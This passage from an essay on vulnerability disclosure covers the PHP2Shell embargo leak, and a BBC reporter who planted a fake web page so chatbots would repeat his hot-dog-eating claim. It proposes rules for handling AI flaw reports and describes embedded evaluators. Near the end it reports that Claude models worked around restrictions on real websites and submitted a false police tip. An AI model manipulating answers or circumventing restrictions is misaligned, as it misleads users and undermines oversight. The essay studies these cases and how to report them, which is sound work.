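That figure is the top of the range, and it is measured from a very low base, because an attack stays secret only if few people use it. It is still strong evidence that many attackers wait for someone else to find the vulnerability. The ten months are evidence against staying silent, because attackers were exploiting these vulnerabilities before the public knew about them.

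An earlier study suggests that a patch can also attract attackers. In *Does Information Security Attack Frequency Increase with Vulnerability Disclosure?* (2006), Ashish Arora, Anand Nandkumar and Rahul Telang found that vulnerabilities with a published patch drew more attacks on average than those still secret or without a patch. When a vendor patched a secret vulnerability, attacks spiked and then declined. A patch shows attackers what the vendor changed, and many users take weeks to install it.

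This matters less for a chatbot that runs on its developer's servers. The developer can change it for everyone at once, so attackers can't target users who are slow to update. Amplification would come mostly before the fix, or after an incomplete one. Models that people download and run themselves are more like ordinary software, except that many copies may never get an update.

### When a rumour is enough

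Finders have traditionally tried to limit amplification by announcing that a flaw exists but withholding the method for exploiting it. AI may be making this less effective. In August 2026 Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who works on the programming language OCaml, reported that he had set his own AI agents to look for a flaw that was not yet public. They found a way to exploit it "just by knowing roughly what it was about", and he could have used that method well before the patch came out. He concluded that open-source projects would have to change how they respond to security problems.

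The programmer Simon Willison agreed that this speed seemed incompatible with embargoes, in which a project tells a few trusted parties about a flaw and asks them to keep it secret until the patch is ready. Schneier (2026) shared both remarks in September in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*. The threat of publication he defended in 2007 may still make vendors act, but if a rumour is enough to produce an attack, even a vague story can endanger users.

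Madhavapeddy's account is one expert's experience with one flaw, and his agents had the big advantage of working on open-source software, whose code anyone can read. An agent investigating a rumour about ChatGPT can't read the model or most of the software around it. It can only send prompts, and OpenAI may notice thousands of odd ones from the same account. But many jailbreaks need only the right wording, and an agent can keep trying different wordings for hours. Reporting that a chatbot "can be tricked" gives an agent very little help, but adding that the trick involves a particular file type or style of conversation narrows the search considerably.

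### The PHP flaws of October 2026

A large test of this argument came a few weeks later, in October 2026, when the maintainers of PHP, a programming language that runs about 70% of websites, had to patch two vulnerabilities. The pair, nicknamed PHP2Shell, could let a stranger run code on a web server.

Greig (2026) reports in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* that a 2024 security audit had found one of the bugs. The PHP team could not agree on how to fix it without breaking other software, and nobody then knew how to turn it into a serious attack, so the work kept stalling. On 11 August 2026, the security firm Calif, which had used AI in its search, reported working attacks. OpenAI and two other firms independently found the same problem. The PHP Foundation, the small non-profit that supports the language, made the fix its top priority and planned to give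 it to the largest web hosts before releasing it publicly on 22 October.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 17 October | Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws |
| 20 October | The flaws' CVE numbers began to circulate on online forums |
| 21 October | Chainguard, a software distributor, published a version containing the fix more than six hours early; PHP then released the patches, a day ahead of plan |
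| 26 October | Decoy servers had recorded more than 50,000 attack requests, but no mass exploitation was known |
| 30 October | Attackers began using one of the flaws against Israeli organisations |
| 2 November | A second wave of attacks reached organisations in other countries |

The leak seems largely accidental. According to Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*, the person responsible had not known about the restrictions. Calif then published a video of its attack by mistake. The firm deleted it quickly, but copies spread, and the PHP Foundation said the copies sped up other people's attempts to build an exploit.

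TechTarget's *PHP2Shell disclosure unravels after leaks forced early patch drop* (2026) quotes Clint Gibler, who leads OpenAI's cyber research team and took part in the embargo. He wrote that as soon as the rumour started, "people everywhere began their own vuln hunting". This is what we would expect from Madhavapeddy's argument. But the PHP Foundation looked at several of the exploits that circulated that evening and found none that worked.

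Attackers made many attempts over the next few days, with few known successes. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that mass activity began shortly after the patches were released, as the 2006 study would suggest. By the morning of 26 October, a Dutch laboratory's decoys had received the 50,000 requests from more than 600 addresses in 70 countries. Most of the addresses were only probing, but 171 were sending actual code, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. A researcher at Perplexity saw 35 attacks succeed, all against decoys he had deliberately made easy to attack. The security company Palo Alto Networks withdrew a statement linking the flaws to an attack on a European government agency.

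*PHP2Shell flaw exploited in chained attacks targeting unpatched Check Point gateways* (David Jones, 2026) describes how attackers later broke into Check Point network security devices that still lacked the patch. They combined the PHP flaw with a second vulnerability that gave them more control. In the first wave, against Israeli organisations, they also used software that destroys data. In mid-November it was still fair to say there had been no mass exploitation, but the attacks had already done harm.

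Security writers disagree about how well the secrecy worked. TechTarget describes a disclosure that fell apart, but Whittaker (2026) thinks in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over* that the embargo largely held and probably saved many servers. The secrecy lasted about ten weeks, long enough to write the fix and get it to the big hosts, and failed only in the last two days. Whittaker also credits luck, because the flaws were hard to exploit. On 3 December, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted.

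The alarm led Britain to take more than 30 government services offline while staff applied the patches, and led several other European governments to shut down websites as a precaution. But without the alarm, many administrators might not have patched in time, so the small number of known victims doesn't show that it was unnecessary.

It is also unclear how much of the harm came from the leak. The first attempt Amazon recorded came three days before the rumour, so at least one attacker had found the flaw independently or learned of it some other way. The attacks on Check Point's devices began nine days after the patches came out, when anyone could study the fix, and might well have happened even if the embargo had held. The leak caused a rush to find the flaws, but the evidence that it caused additional break-ins is weak.

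### The BBC's hot-dog test

PHP's maintainers tried to keep a method secret, but in February 2026 the BBC published a method for manipulating AI answers that almost anybody could use. Thomas Germain, a BBC technology reporter, had heard from Lily Ray, a search engine expert, that companies were doing this on a large scale simply by publishing flattering articles on their own websites. He wanted to see whether it was that easy.

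Germain spent about 20 minutes writing a page for his personal website that ranked technology journalists by their hot dog eating. He put himself first, claiming to have eaten 7.5 hot dogs at a made-up South Dakota championship. The others were invented people and real reporters who had let him use their names. Germain explains in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that he picked a silly subject to draw attention to a serious problem, and that calling himself the best technology reporter might have been unethical.

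Within 24 hours, Google's Gemini app, its AI Overviews and OpenAI's ChatGPT were presenting his claim as fact. Anthropic's Claude did not, although Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* says it may just have been slower to pick up the page. A second page, about traffic police who were good with hula hoops, had much the same effect.

Reports differ on whether the trick still worked after it was published. The Donut's *It’s surprisingly easy to ‘hack’ the leading AI chatbots*, dated 24 February, reports that AI Overviews had still repeated the hot-dog claim late the night before, after several articles had explained the hoax. When Gizmodo checked, Google instead answered that no prominent technology journalists were known for competitive hot-dog eating. ChatGPT made up a hypothetical ranking without Germain and, when pressed, described the claim about him as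 misleading or humorous. Google may have changed something between the two checks, or its answers may have varied from one search to the next.

The hula-hoop page still worked when the host of Scientific American's podcast tried it during her interview with Germain. Google's summary named two of the officers he had invented and described their routines. So even if Google had corrected the famous example, it had not fixed the underlying weakness.

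Katie Notopoulos, a reporter at Business Insider, tried to take the title from Germain by publishing an article that said she had won a later contest. The chatbot still named Germain as champion. He thought this was mainly because the BBC and several blogs had by then repeated his claim while reporting that it was false. If he is right, the coverage made his false claim harder to displace.

It is difficult to trace whether people with worse motives have copied a technique from a news story. In September, *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reported an FBI allegation that two people had taken $1.3 million from dozens of women, using manipulated AI Overviews to help one of the pair pass as an American football player. Nothing publicly links this case to the BBC's story. Marketers were using the technique before Germain heard of it, and he had found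 misleading AI answers about health products and retirement savings that came from companies' own promotional material. His article therefore taught professionals little. It may have taught amateurs something, but it also showed many more readers why to check the source of an AI recommendation.

Google and OpenAI told Germain that they already knew about the problem and were working on it. Google added that its ranking systems kept search results "99% spam-free", but that figure describes search results in general and is weak evidence about questions that have only one source. Google later updated its spam policies to explicitly cover attempts to manipulate AI answers. According to eWeek's *Google AI Search Manipulation Sparks New Spam Crackdown*, Google said the new wording only clarified rules it already enforced. The BBC's investigation probably had some influence on the wording, though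 Google did not credit it in that explanation.

A written policy doesn't stop anyone from putting up a web page. *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard* (Southern, 2026) cites Cornell Tech research on why Google would find the rule difficult to enforce at the source. Still, *Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds* (Rijo, 2026) reported in October Ray's finding that AI Overviews' citations of lists in which a company ranks itself first had fallen by 38%. When AI answers did use such a list, 83% left out the company that had written it. These figures cover one kind of manipulation, and most of the citations remain.

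Publishing the whole method was reasonable in this case. People who wanted to abuse it already knew it, any accurate description of the problem would have revealed it, and readers could protect themselves as soon as they understood it. Few jailbreaks meet all three conditions.

### An illustrative sum

The amount of harm depends a lot on whether the company fixes the flaw. Suppose a flaw does harm only when attackers exploit it, they harm 20 people a week, and the company has ignored a private report. If nobody publicizes the flaw and it stays unfixed for 26 weeks, attackers will harm 520 people.

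Suppose a newspaper publishes everything. Misuse jumps to 150 people a week, but the embarrassed company fixes the flaw completely in two weeks, so the total is 300. If the paper leaves out the method, misuse rises only to 40 a week. The company is under slightly less pressure and takes three weeks to fix the flaw, so the total is 120. Both stories are better than silence, and the one without the method is much better.

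The result changes if the fix only halves the weekly harm, as a filter that catches some wordings might. After full publication, 75 people a week are still harmed for the remaining 24 weeks, which adds 1,800. After publication without the method, 20 people a week are still harmed for 23 weeks, which adds 460.

| What the newspaper does | People harmed in 26 weeks if the fix is complete | People harmed if the fix halves the weekly harm |
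|---|---|---|
| Publishes nothing | 520 | 520 |
| Publishes everything | 300 | 2,100 |
| Publishes without the method | 120 | 580 |

If the fix stops the method only half the time, publishing either story harms more people than silence. The full story does far more harm, because the method stays public and still works half the time. The story without the method harms only 60 more people than silence, and that gap doesn't grow after the fix because the weekly harm returns to the original 20.

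With the same numbers, publishing everything, including the method, is better than silence only if the fix removes at least 94% of the harm. If the method is left out, the fix needs to remove only 57%. Someone who doubts the company can repair the flaw properly therefore has a strong reason to leave the method out.

They also show why a private report is worth trying first. If the company would have fixed the flaw in under six weeks without press coverage, fewer than 120 people would have been harmed, a smaller number than with either story.

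Madhavapeddy's argument could undermine the case for the middle option. If AI agents can immediately work out the method from a vague story, misuse still rises to 150 a week and lasts three weeks, for a total of 450. That is worse than full publication, because withholding the method protects nobody and the company takes a week longer to fix the flaw. The events in October suggest that this is too pessimistic for a flaw that is hard to exploit, but it could be right for an easy one.

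The sum leaves out a great deal:

- It counts every harmed person equally, although one may lose an afternoon and another a life.
- It assumes that the story produces a fix. If the company does nothing, full publication harms 3,900 people in 26 weeks.
- It keeps misuse at the higher level until the fix, and at half that level afterwards. In practice, many people who try a trick out of curiosity will lose interest.
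- It treats the flaw as a problem for one company. The published method may also work on rival chatbots, whose developers have not started on a fix.
- It ignores what other companies learn. A company that sees a competitor embarrassed may answer its own reports faster, and this could prevent more harm than the original flaw caused.
- It gives readers no way to protect themselves.

The last omission matters most for flaws like the cleaning advice. Suppose this flaw also harms 20 people a week, and a story persuades a quarter of those at risk to check cleaning advice elsewhere. The number of people harmed immediately falls to 15 a week, for a total of 390 over 26 weeks even if the company never fixes the flaw. No attackers use the story to harm more people, so publishing is better than silence from the first day.

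### Transluce's policy

The August 2026 *Responsible Disclosure Policy* of Transluce, an American non-profit that tests AI systems, sets different terms for security vulnerabilities and behavioural flaws.

A flaw counts as a security vulnerability if it is reproducible, people widely agree that it is undesirable, malicious users could soon do concrete harm with it, and a specific technical fix exists. Transluce tells the developer first and generally publishes within 60 days, unless both sides agree on a delay and the developer is making a good-faith effort. If the flaw may affect other companies' systems, Transluce may tell those companies too.

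This category includes a few weaknesses in what a model will say, such as universal jailbreaks and weaknesses that concern biological or cyber weapons. They fit awkwardly because universal jailbreaks often have no specific fix. But it makes sense to treat them like security holes, since their details mainly help attackers.

Most other problems with a model's answers count as behavioural flaws, such as flattery, manipulation or bad responses to users in a mental-health crisis. For these, Transluce decides case by case whether to warn the developer before publishing. It considers whether a feasible fix exists, whether the developer is likely to make it during the notice period, and whether secrecy in the meantime would help or hurt the public. Transluce acknowledges in its policy that publicity can help people choose safer products.

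By these criteria, the researcher with the cleaning advice would have little reason to keep quiet. The company could block the worst wording within days, but it has ignored her report, and secrecy protects only the company. A developer might object that case-by-case judgement lets an evaluator publish whenever a story would get attention. That worry is fair because Transluce also benefits from attention, but its published criteria at least let outsiders criticise particular decisions.

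Under the exceptions in its policy, Transluce may withhold details that would foreseeably do more harm than good, especially for models that nobody can patch because people have downloaded them. It may hold back some test prompts to check later whether a developer fixed the underlying problem or only the published examples. It may also skip advance notice for developers that offer researchers no safe harbor or have retaliated against them. A confidentiality agreement that Transluce signs to get special access to a system can also override the policy.

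Transluce wrote the policy to be consistent with AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum that sets minimum conditions for independent third-party evaluations. Under Requirement 5.4, evaluators must publish and follow a policy for disclosing the vulnerabilities they find. A developer can then read the terms before any dispute starts. A finder working alone could post a short policy online for the same reason.

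### From a warning to full detail

A finder and a journalist can choose among several levels of detail.

| What to publish | When it fits |
|---|---|
| A warning alone: the product, the danger and what users should do | Attackers could easily work out the rest, the flaw is still open, and users can protect themselves |
| The warning with measured results: how often the product failed, on which dates, and what the company replied | The flaw is still open, but the results give little hint of the method |
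| A general account of the weakness, with edited transcripts | The company has fixed the flaw and the fix has survived a retest with new wordings, but related products may still have it |
| Full detail, including the exact inputs | The flaw harms people who use the product normally; or attackers already use the method widely; or a complete fix has reached everyone |

The second level will suit most stories about a jailbreak that still works. Readers learn how serious the problem is and can compare products, and the company has to respond to a specific number. Trail of Bits, one of the firms that found the PHP flaws, did something similar in October. It did not release its exploit, but its chief executive said the exploit worked against ordinary server configurations, so administrators knew how urgent the patch was.

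It is safer to publish too little detail at first than too much. A newspaper can add the method a month later if the company has fixed the flaw, but it can't take the method back, as Calif found when copies of its deleted video spread. Screenshots need particular care because a reporter may remove a prompt from the text but leave it legible in the picture. A story that omits the method but links to a forum explaining it still gives readers the method.

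The researcher can let the newspaper print her exact question about the bathroom floor. She should keep a few reworded versions private for the retest, as Transluce does with some of its prompts. A finder who got usable weapon instructions from a chatbot should stay at the first level even after a fix, because the instructions would still work without the chatbot.

For a model that people run on their own computers, the last condition in the table may never hold. The developer can publish a safer version but can't recall the old one, so anyone who wants to misuse the flaw can keep the old copy. A detailed story would give attackers a method that works indefinitely. A warning can still help businesses that have built products on the model, because they can switch to another one.

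## What would make press pressure unnecessary

The cleaning advice would interest a newspaper, but many other flaws wouldn't. Someone who can't get a reporter's attention still needs the company to act, so a replacement for the press would have to do what a journalist's questions and story do.

### What journalists provide

The press supplies urgency, a judgement independent of the company, publicity, and access to people who can order a fix. The table rates the press and its alternatives on these four points.

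| | Urgency | Independence from the company | Publicity | Access to people who can decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press | High until the story runs | High | High, if the flaw makes a good story | High, through communications staff |
| Better intake | High, if the company accepts time limits | Low, unless an outsider hears appeals | Low, unless the company keeps a public log | High, if one person is responsible for the reports |
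| Bounties | The company sets the pace | Low, since the company sets the scope and judges the reports | Low, since many require silence | Good for security flaws, poor for advice |
| Coordinators | Moderate, since they can set a publication date | High | Moderate, mostly among specialists | Moderate, through security teams |
| Regulators | Usually low, but high when they set a short deadline | High | Varies | High, since some can question executives |
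| Evaluators inside labs | Low for an outsider's report | Partial, since the company chooses them | Partial, since the company can redact | High |

Better intake of flaw reports looks the most promising because the company could remove the weaknesses in the current process by changing its own rules. But without a deadline, well-organised reports could still wait indefinitely, so the value of better intake depends largely on whether deadlines work without the threat of press coverage.

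### Evidence from Project Zero

Project Zero, Google's vulnerability team, has the best record on this question, and the timing of the fixes is more informative than the overall rate of 95.5%. Since February 2015, it has extended its 90-day deadline by 14 days if the vendor commits to shipping a fix in that time. Of the 1,927 vulnerabilities under this rule by July 2025, vendors fixed 1,629 within 90 days and 238 of the remaining 298 during the 14 extra days.

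Vendors fixed 80% of the flaws left at day 90 in the next two weeks. At their average rate over the first 90 days, they would have fixed about 25%. The remaining flaws were presumably harder than average, which makes the rush more striking. Vendors most likely sped up because they were working towards the date.

Release schedules explain part of the timing. Schoen (2022) analysed the team's reports from 2019 to 2021 and found that Microsoft needed the extra days for 15 of 80 fixed flaws. Schoen suspected that Microsoft's monthly update schedule was the reason, since a fix that is ready on day 85 may have to wait for the next release. The vendor still had to get the fix into that release rather than the one after.

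Over those three years, the average time to a fix fell from 67 days to 52. The 90-day limit stayed the same, so it can't by itself explain the improvement. Schoen also warns that the samples were small and the team's targets changed.

If a vendor says it won't fix a flaw, Project Zero publishes the technical details along with its own assessment of the vendor's answer. In the team's experience, vendors have judged its reports more carefully since they learned that a refusal leads to publication.

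Several of the conditions behind this record are missing for chatbots:

- Vendors rarely dispute Project Zero's findings. They declined to fix only 14 of the 376 flaws it reported from 2019 to 2021. By contrast, about half of the company policies that take a position on harmful output exclude it.
- A patch has a release date, but somebody has to decide whether a lower failure rate counts as a fix.
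- Vendors know that Project Zero will publish and that people will read it. The same threat from a stranger is much weaker. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* recounts that when Boucher and colleagues reported a weakness in several commercial language models, they got little response and most providers did not fix it at the time.

Schoen found that a fix to WebKit, the engine of Apple's Safari browser, took about 12 days to appear in the public code and another 61 to reach users. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can skip most of those 61 days, so once it has agreed that the behaviour is a flaw, it has less need for 90 days than a phone maker does.

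### An intake that could work

An unknown finder can't make a deadline credible, but the company can by promising in advance that she may publish. The promise has to come with rules about who decides and when. In the research reviewed by the Edinburgh study, bug hunters repeatedly complain of slow replies, disputes over severity and thin feedback, so even the way companies handle security reports is an imperfect model. The following rules would address those complaints. The numbers are suggestions, mostly borrowed from existing policies.

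| Rule | What the company promises | Existing practice it resembles |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | To accept any answer that breaks a published rule or could seriously hurt someone, even if nobody attacked the system | Some companies take such reports by e-mail, without a promised reply |
| Named owner | To make one person responsible, with the authority to get a product changed | Security teams often have one |
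| Time limits | To acknowledge a report in three working days and decide on it in 15 days | OpenAI aims for three business days on security reports |
| Reasons for refusal | To state in writing which rule it applied, how many trials it ran and what it found | Project Zero publishes vendors' refusals |
| Appeal | To let a panel outside the company decide disputes within 15 days | The panel at DEF CON in 2024 |
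| Right to publish | To let the finder publish after 45 days, or at once after a refusal she does not appeal | CERT/CC's 45-day policy |
| Public log | To list each report within a week and add the outcome later | Project Zero's log |

Suppose the researcher submits her transcript under these rules. The named owner acknowledges it within three working days and has the chatbot answer the question 300 times. It gives the dangerous advice 41 times, or about 14%, close to the 15% she found. On day 12 the company accepts the flaw and tells her what it plans to change. On day 40 it announces a fix, and she repeats her test with the original question and ten rewordings. She can publish on day 45 whether or not the fix has worked, and she hasn't had to persuade a reporter to cover the flaw.

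If the company refuses, it has to give a reason that somebody else can check. It would have difficulty calling the answer a one-off error after 41 bad answers in 300. It could argue instead that its rules do not cover household chemicals, and the panel would then decide whether a reasonable user would expect them to.

Forty-five days is too long to wait when people are already getting hurt. Google Project Zero shortens its deadline to seven days when attackers are using a vulnerability, and the same limit would suit a flaw that has put a user in hospital. If a model gives advice that could poison someone, its developer should let the finder warn users immediately.

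The right to publish would cover the flaw's existence, its measured rate and the correspondence with the company. It would not automatically cover a method that mainly helps attackers, which the finder would withhold until a fix had passed a retest. The panel could settle disagreements about such methods.

The log could follow the one Willis (2025) introduced at Project Zero. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, the team publishes the vendor's name, the product, the date and the deadline, but no technical details. Willis called it "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers". Describing a flaw as "dangerous household advice" would be harmless. But an entry for a jailbreak should name only the product, because AI agents can sometimes find the flaw from a small hint.

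A company could withdraw these promises whenever they became inconvenient. Schools and government departments that buy chatbots could prevent this by writing the promises into their contracts, and regulators could ask for the same terms in a settlement.

### What a company could reasonably object to

Companies would worry most about the number of reports. AI has made plausible reports easy to write, which has already led GitHub to split its bounty. A company that gets 2,000 reports a month and spends 15 minutes on each would need 500 hours of work a month, or about three full-time staff. A large developer can easily afford that, but a start-up with ten employees can't.

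A company can automate much of the checking of behavioural reports. If a report includes the exact question and a claimed failure rate, a program can ask the question 100 times before any employee reads the report. A flaw that occurs 7% of the time would almost certainly appear at least once. Automated checking works badly for a conversation that went wrong after three weeks, and somebody with medical training may still have to judge the answers. But it would filter out many invented reports, and the company could group reworded versions of one jailbreak into a single case.

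The company could also start counting toward its deadline only when a report contains a full transcript and the number of trials. This would discourage junk reports, but it would also exclude a frightened parent with one screenshot. A fair compromise would be to acknowledge incomplete reports and tell the sender what is missing. For serious dangers, the company should run the trials itself.

People also disagree about what a chatbot should say. One user may report an answer about abortion as dangerous, and another may report the refusal to give it. The intake rules do not require the company to agree with either. The panel would decide only whether an answer broke the company's published rules or put someone in serious danger, and leave the rules to the company. A company could respond by making its rules vaguer, but then it would have trouble justifying a refusal in writing.

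The hardest flaws to handle are those that nobody knows how to fix. A strict deadline might push the company to block every question about household chemicals, which would also stop people from learning which ones not to mix. A better rule would let the company close such a case by explaining publicly what it can't fix, how often the failure occurs and what users should do in the meantime. The company could then reopen the case with each new model.

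Some flaws will need more time, but extensions can be rare. Project Zero has extended its deadline in 10 of 2,103 cases, including an extension to 216 days for Spectre and Meltdown, which were flaws in processor design. Each extension should appear in the log with a reason, since a deadline would do little to constrain a company that could extend it quietly.

### Evaluators inside the labs

Anthropic and OpenAI have recently brought outside evaluators into their offices. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. The team has six people, who work on Anthropic's premises with its equipment (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) emphasises that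 Anthropic can't veto METR's reports. Anthropic can, however, require redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

A power to redact can matter nearly as much as a veto. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to keep out confidential information that could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had redacted material, and say whether its findings depended on that material.

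METR did use its freedom to disagree. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Readers now know about a disagreement that Anthropic might not have publicised, but they can't settle it without the missing evidence. Cotra had argued in September, in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), that nobody can develop safety standards by relying on opaque judgement.

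OpenAI's arrangement is more limited. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, covers METR, Transluce, Apollo Research (which studies whether models deceive their developers) and Goodfire (which studies models' inner workings). Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to subvert their own alignment or the controls on them. OpenAI agreed that Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. This is valuable because readers can then tell whether Apollo found no problems or was unable to look for them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well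 OpenAI's internal tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access in September. The pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of evaluators but thought the pilot did not meet Altman's pledge.

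Gyges (2026) criticized the whole approach more harshly in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing in September that METR was too small and too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it gave METR. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Its public disagreement with Anthropic in November is some evidence that the two are not too close, though the disagreement was mild and concerned a threshold. The criticism about authority still holds, since Anthropic invited METR in and no known law stops Anthropic from ending the arrangement.

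*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) examined audits in fields such as finance and health. It concluded that effective outside auditors need access to the system, clear standards, published results, and independence in how they are chosen and paid. The embedded evaluators have good access and can publish a good deal, but the company picks them and agrees with them what they will examine. Auditors in most of the fields studied also work to specific standards, but few such standards exist yet for the risks that METR and Apollo investigate.

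None of this helps the researcher with the cleaning advice much. The evaluators look for deception, loss of control and faster AI research, and nobody has asked them to read reports from the public. She can't join them or get them to look at her transcript. They may also overlook harms that outsiders notice. Raji and colleagues point out that America's standards institute tested face recognition regularly for years but measured differences between demographic groups only after *Gender Shades*.

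A company could have its embedded evaluators, who already have the access, also read a random sample of refused reports every quarter. If they reviewed 50 refusals and thought 20 were wrong, they could publish that figure without revealing any secrets or methods of attack. The finder would then no longer depend entirely on the company's word. The review would come too late to replace an appeal, but it would make careless refusals more embarrassing.

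### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators inside a company depend on what its employees are willing to tell them. On 9 October 2026, about five weeks before it announced its pilot, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026).

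OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three researchers broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared OpenAI's communications about the firings had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

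Outsiders can't tell from these statements who is right, and both accounts may be partly true. Someone can break a confidentiality rule while raising a sound concern, and a company can enforce a real rule more strictly against people who annoy it. Raji and colleagues illustrate the conflicts of interest in internal oversight with a similar dispute, in which Google dismissed AI researchers after blocking them from publishing criticism of large language models.

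Whoever is right, other employees who think the company wrongly closed a report may now hesitate to mention it to an evaluator. OpenAI's November protocols cover discussions with employees. A written list of what staff may tell evaluators without asking first would protect both sides, because without one, employees learn where the limit is only after crossing it.

### When the company reports on itself

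Outsiders can't see some failures, so only the company can report them. On the day OpenAI announced the dismissals, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026). Its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some that belonged to US government agencies. In most cases, the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

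In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, but the police still called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (October 2026).

A journalist could hardly have found this, because the police had a spam message with no obvious link to an AI company, and only Anthropic had the records of what its model had done. Anthropic also restricted its models without waiting for a scandal. The case is good evidence that a company can find and disclose its own failures, including some that press pressure would miss.

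The delay shows why self-disclosure isn't enough. Anthropic had moved much faster with the break-ins during Irregular's hacking tests, making them public a week after it began searching its records. But it began that search only after OpenAI had disclosed a similar problem. Prompt disclosure matters little if a company takes two months to find the incident.

Anthropic also chose what to investigate and how to describe it. "Minimal" may fairly describe one spam message, but a detective who had spent a week on the tip would have disagreed. A company that reports on itself should therefore state when the event happened, when staff noticed it and when they told the people affected. With those dates, readers can tell whether a delay came from poor monitoring or a decision to wait.

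Self-disclosure also mainly covers flaws the company looks for. It does little for someone whose report the company has rejected, because the company has judged that there is nothing to disclose.

### Figures an outsider could check

A company can promise all of this and still run a poor intake. Five figures, published every quarter, would make that harder to hide:

- the median time to a first reply written for that report, with unanswered reports included;
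- the share of reports the company decided on within its time limit;
- the share it fixed before the finder published;
- the share still fixed in a retest a month later;
- for incidents the company found itself, the median time from the event to the first notice to the people affected.

Outsiders can already calculate some of these from Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency*. On 3 November 2026, its log for that year listed 107 reports. Vendors had closed 57 of them, in a median of 42 days. That median makes vendors look faster than they are, because it excludes reports that were still open, and a flaw reported in the autumn could be among the 57 only if the vendor had fixed it quickly.

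Counting only the 46 reports whose 90 days had run out is fairer. Vendors had fixed 37 of them (80%) within 90 days and three slightly later, and six were still open. Including those six raises the median to about 70 days. Five of the six concerned Google's own Android software or Pixel phones, and two of those five had been open for 231 days. So anyone can see from the public log that even Google's own team, with a public deadline, can't always get Google to fix a flaw on time.

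The same problem would arise with chatbots. Suppose a company receives ten reports in a quarter. It replies to seven, after 1, 2, 2, 3, 5, 9 and 20 days, and ignores three. It accepts five as flaws. It fixes four of those before the finders publish, and three of the fixes pass a retest.

| Measure | What the company might advertise | With all ten reports included |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to first reply | 3 days | 7 days |
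| Fixed before publication | 4 of 5, or 80% | 4 of 10, or 40% |
| Fixed before publication and still fixed a month later | 3 of 4, or 75% | 3 of 10, or 30% |

Both columns are accurate, but the right-hand one is more useful to someone deciding whether to report a flaw. It is also imperfect, since some of the ten reports may have been wrong and deserved a refusal. The company should therefore publish the number of refusals and how many the panel overturned. Ten reports are also too few for a ranking, because a result of 4 in 10 is consistent with an underlying rate from about 17% to 69%.

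A company could improve its figures by encouraging trivial reports and answering them quickly, so it should give separate figures for serious flaws. Outsiders can also test how companies handle reports, as CCDH roughly did in 2025 when it sent OpenAI 20 reports and got one reply. A consumer group could run a more rigorous test by sending each large developer the same 20 well-documented flaws every six months, from ordinary accounts and without mentioning the press. It would then time the replies and retest the flaws.
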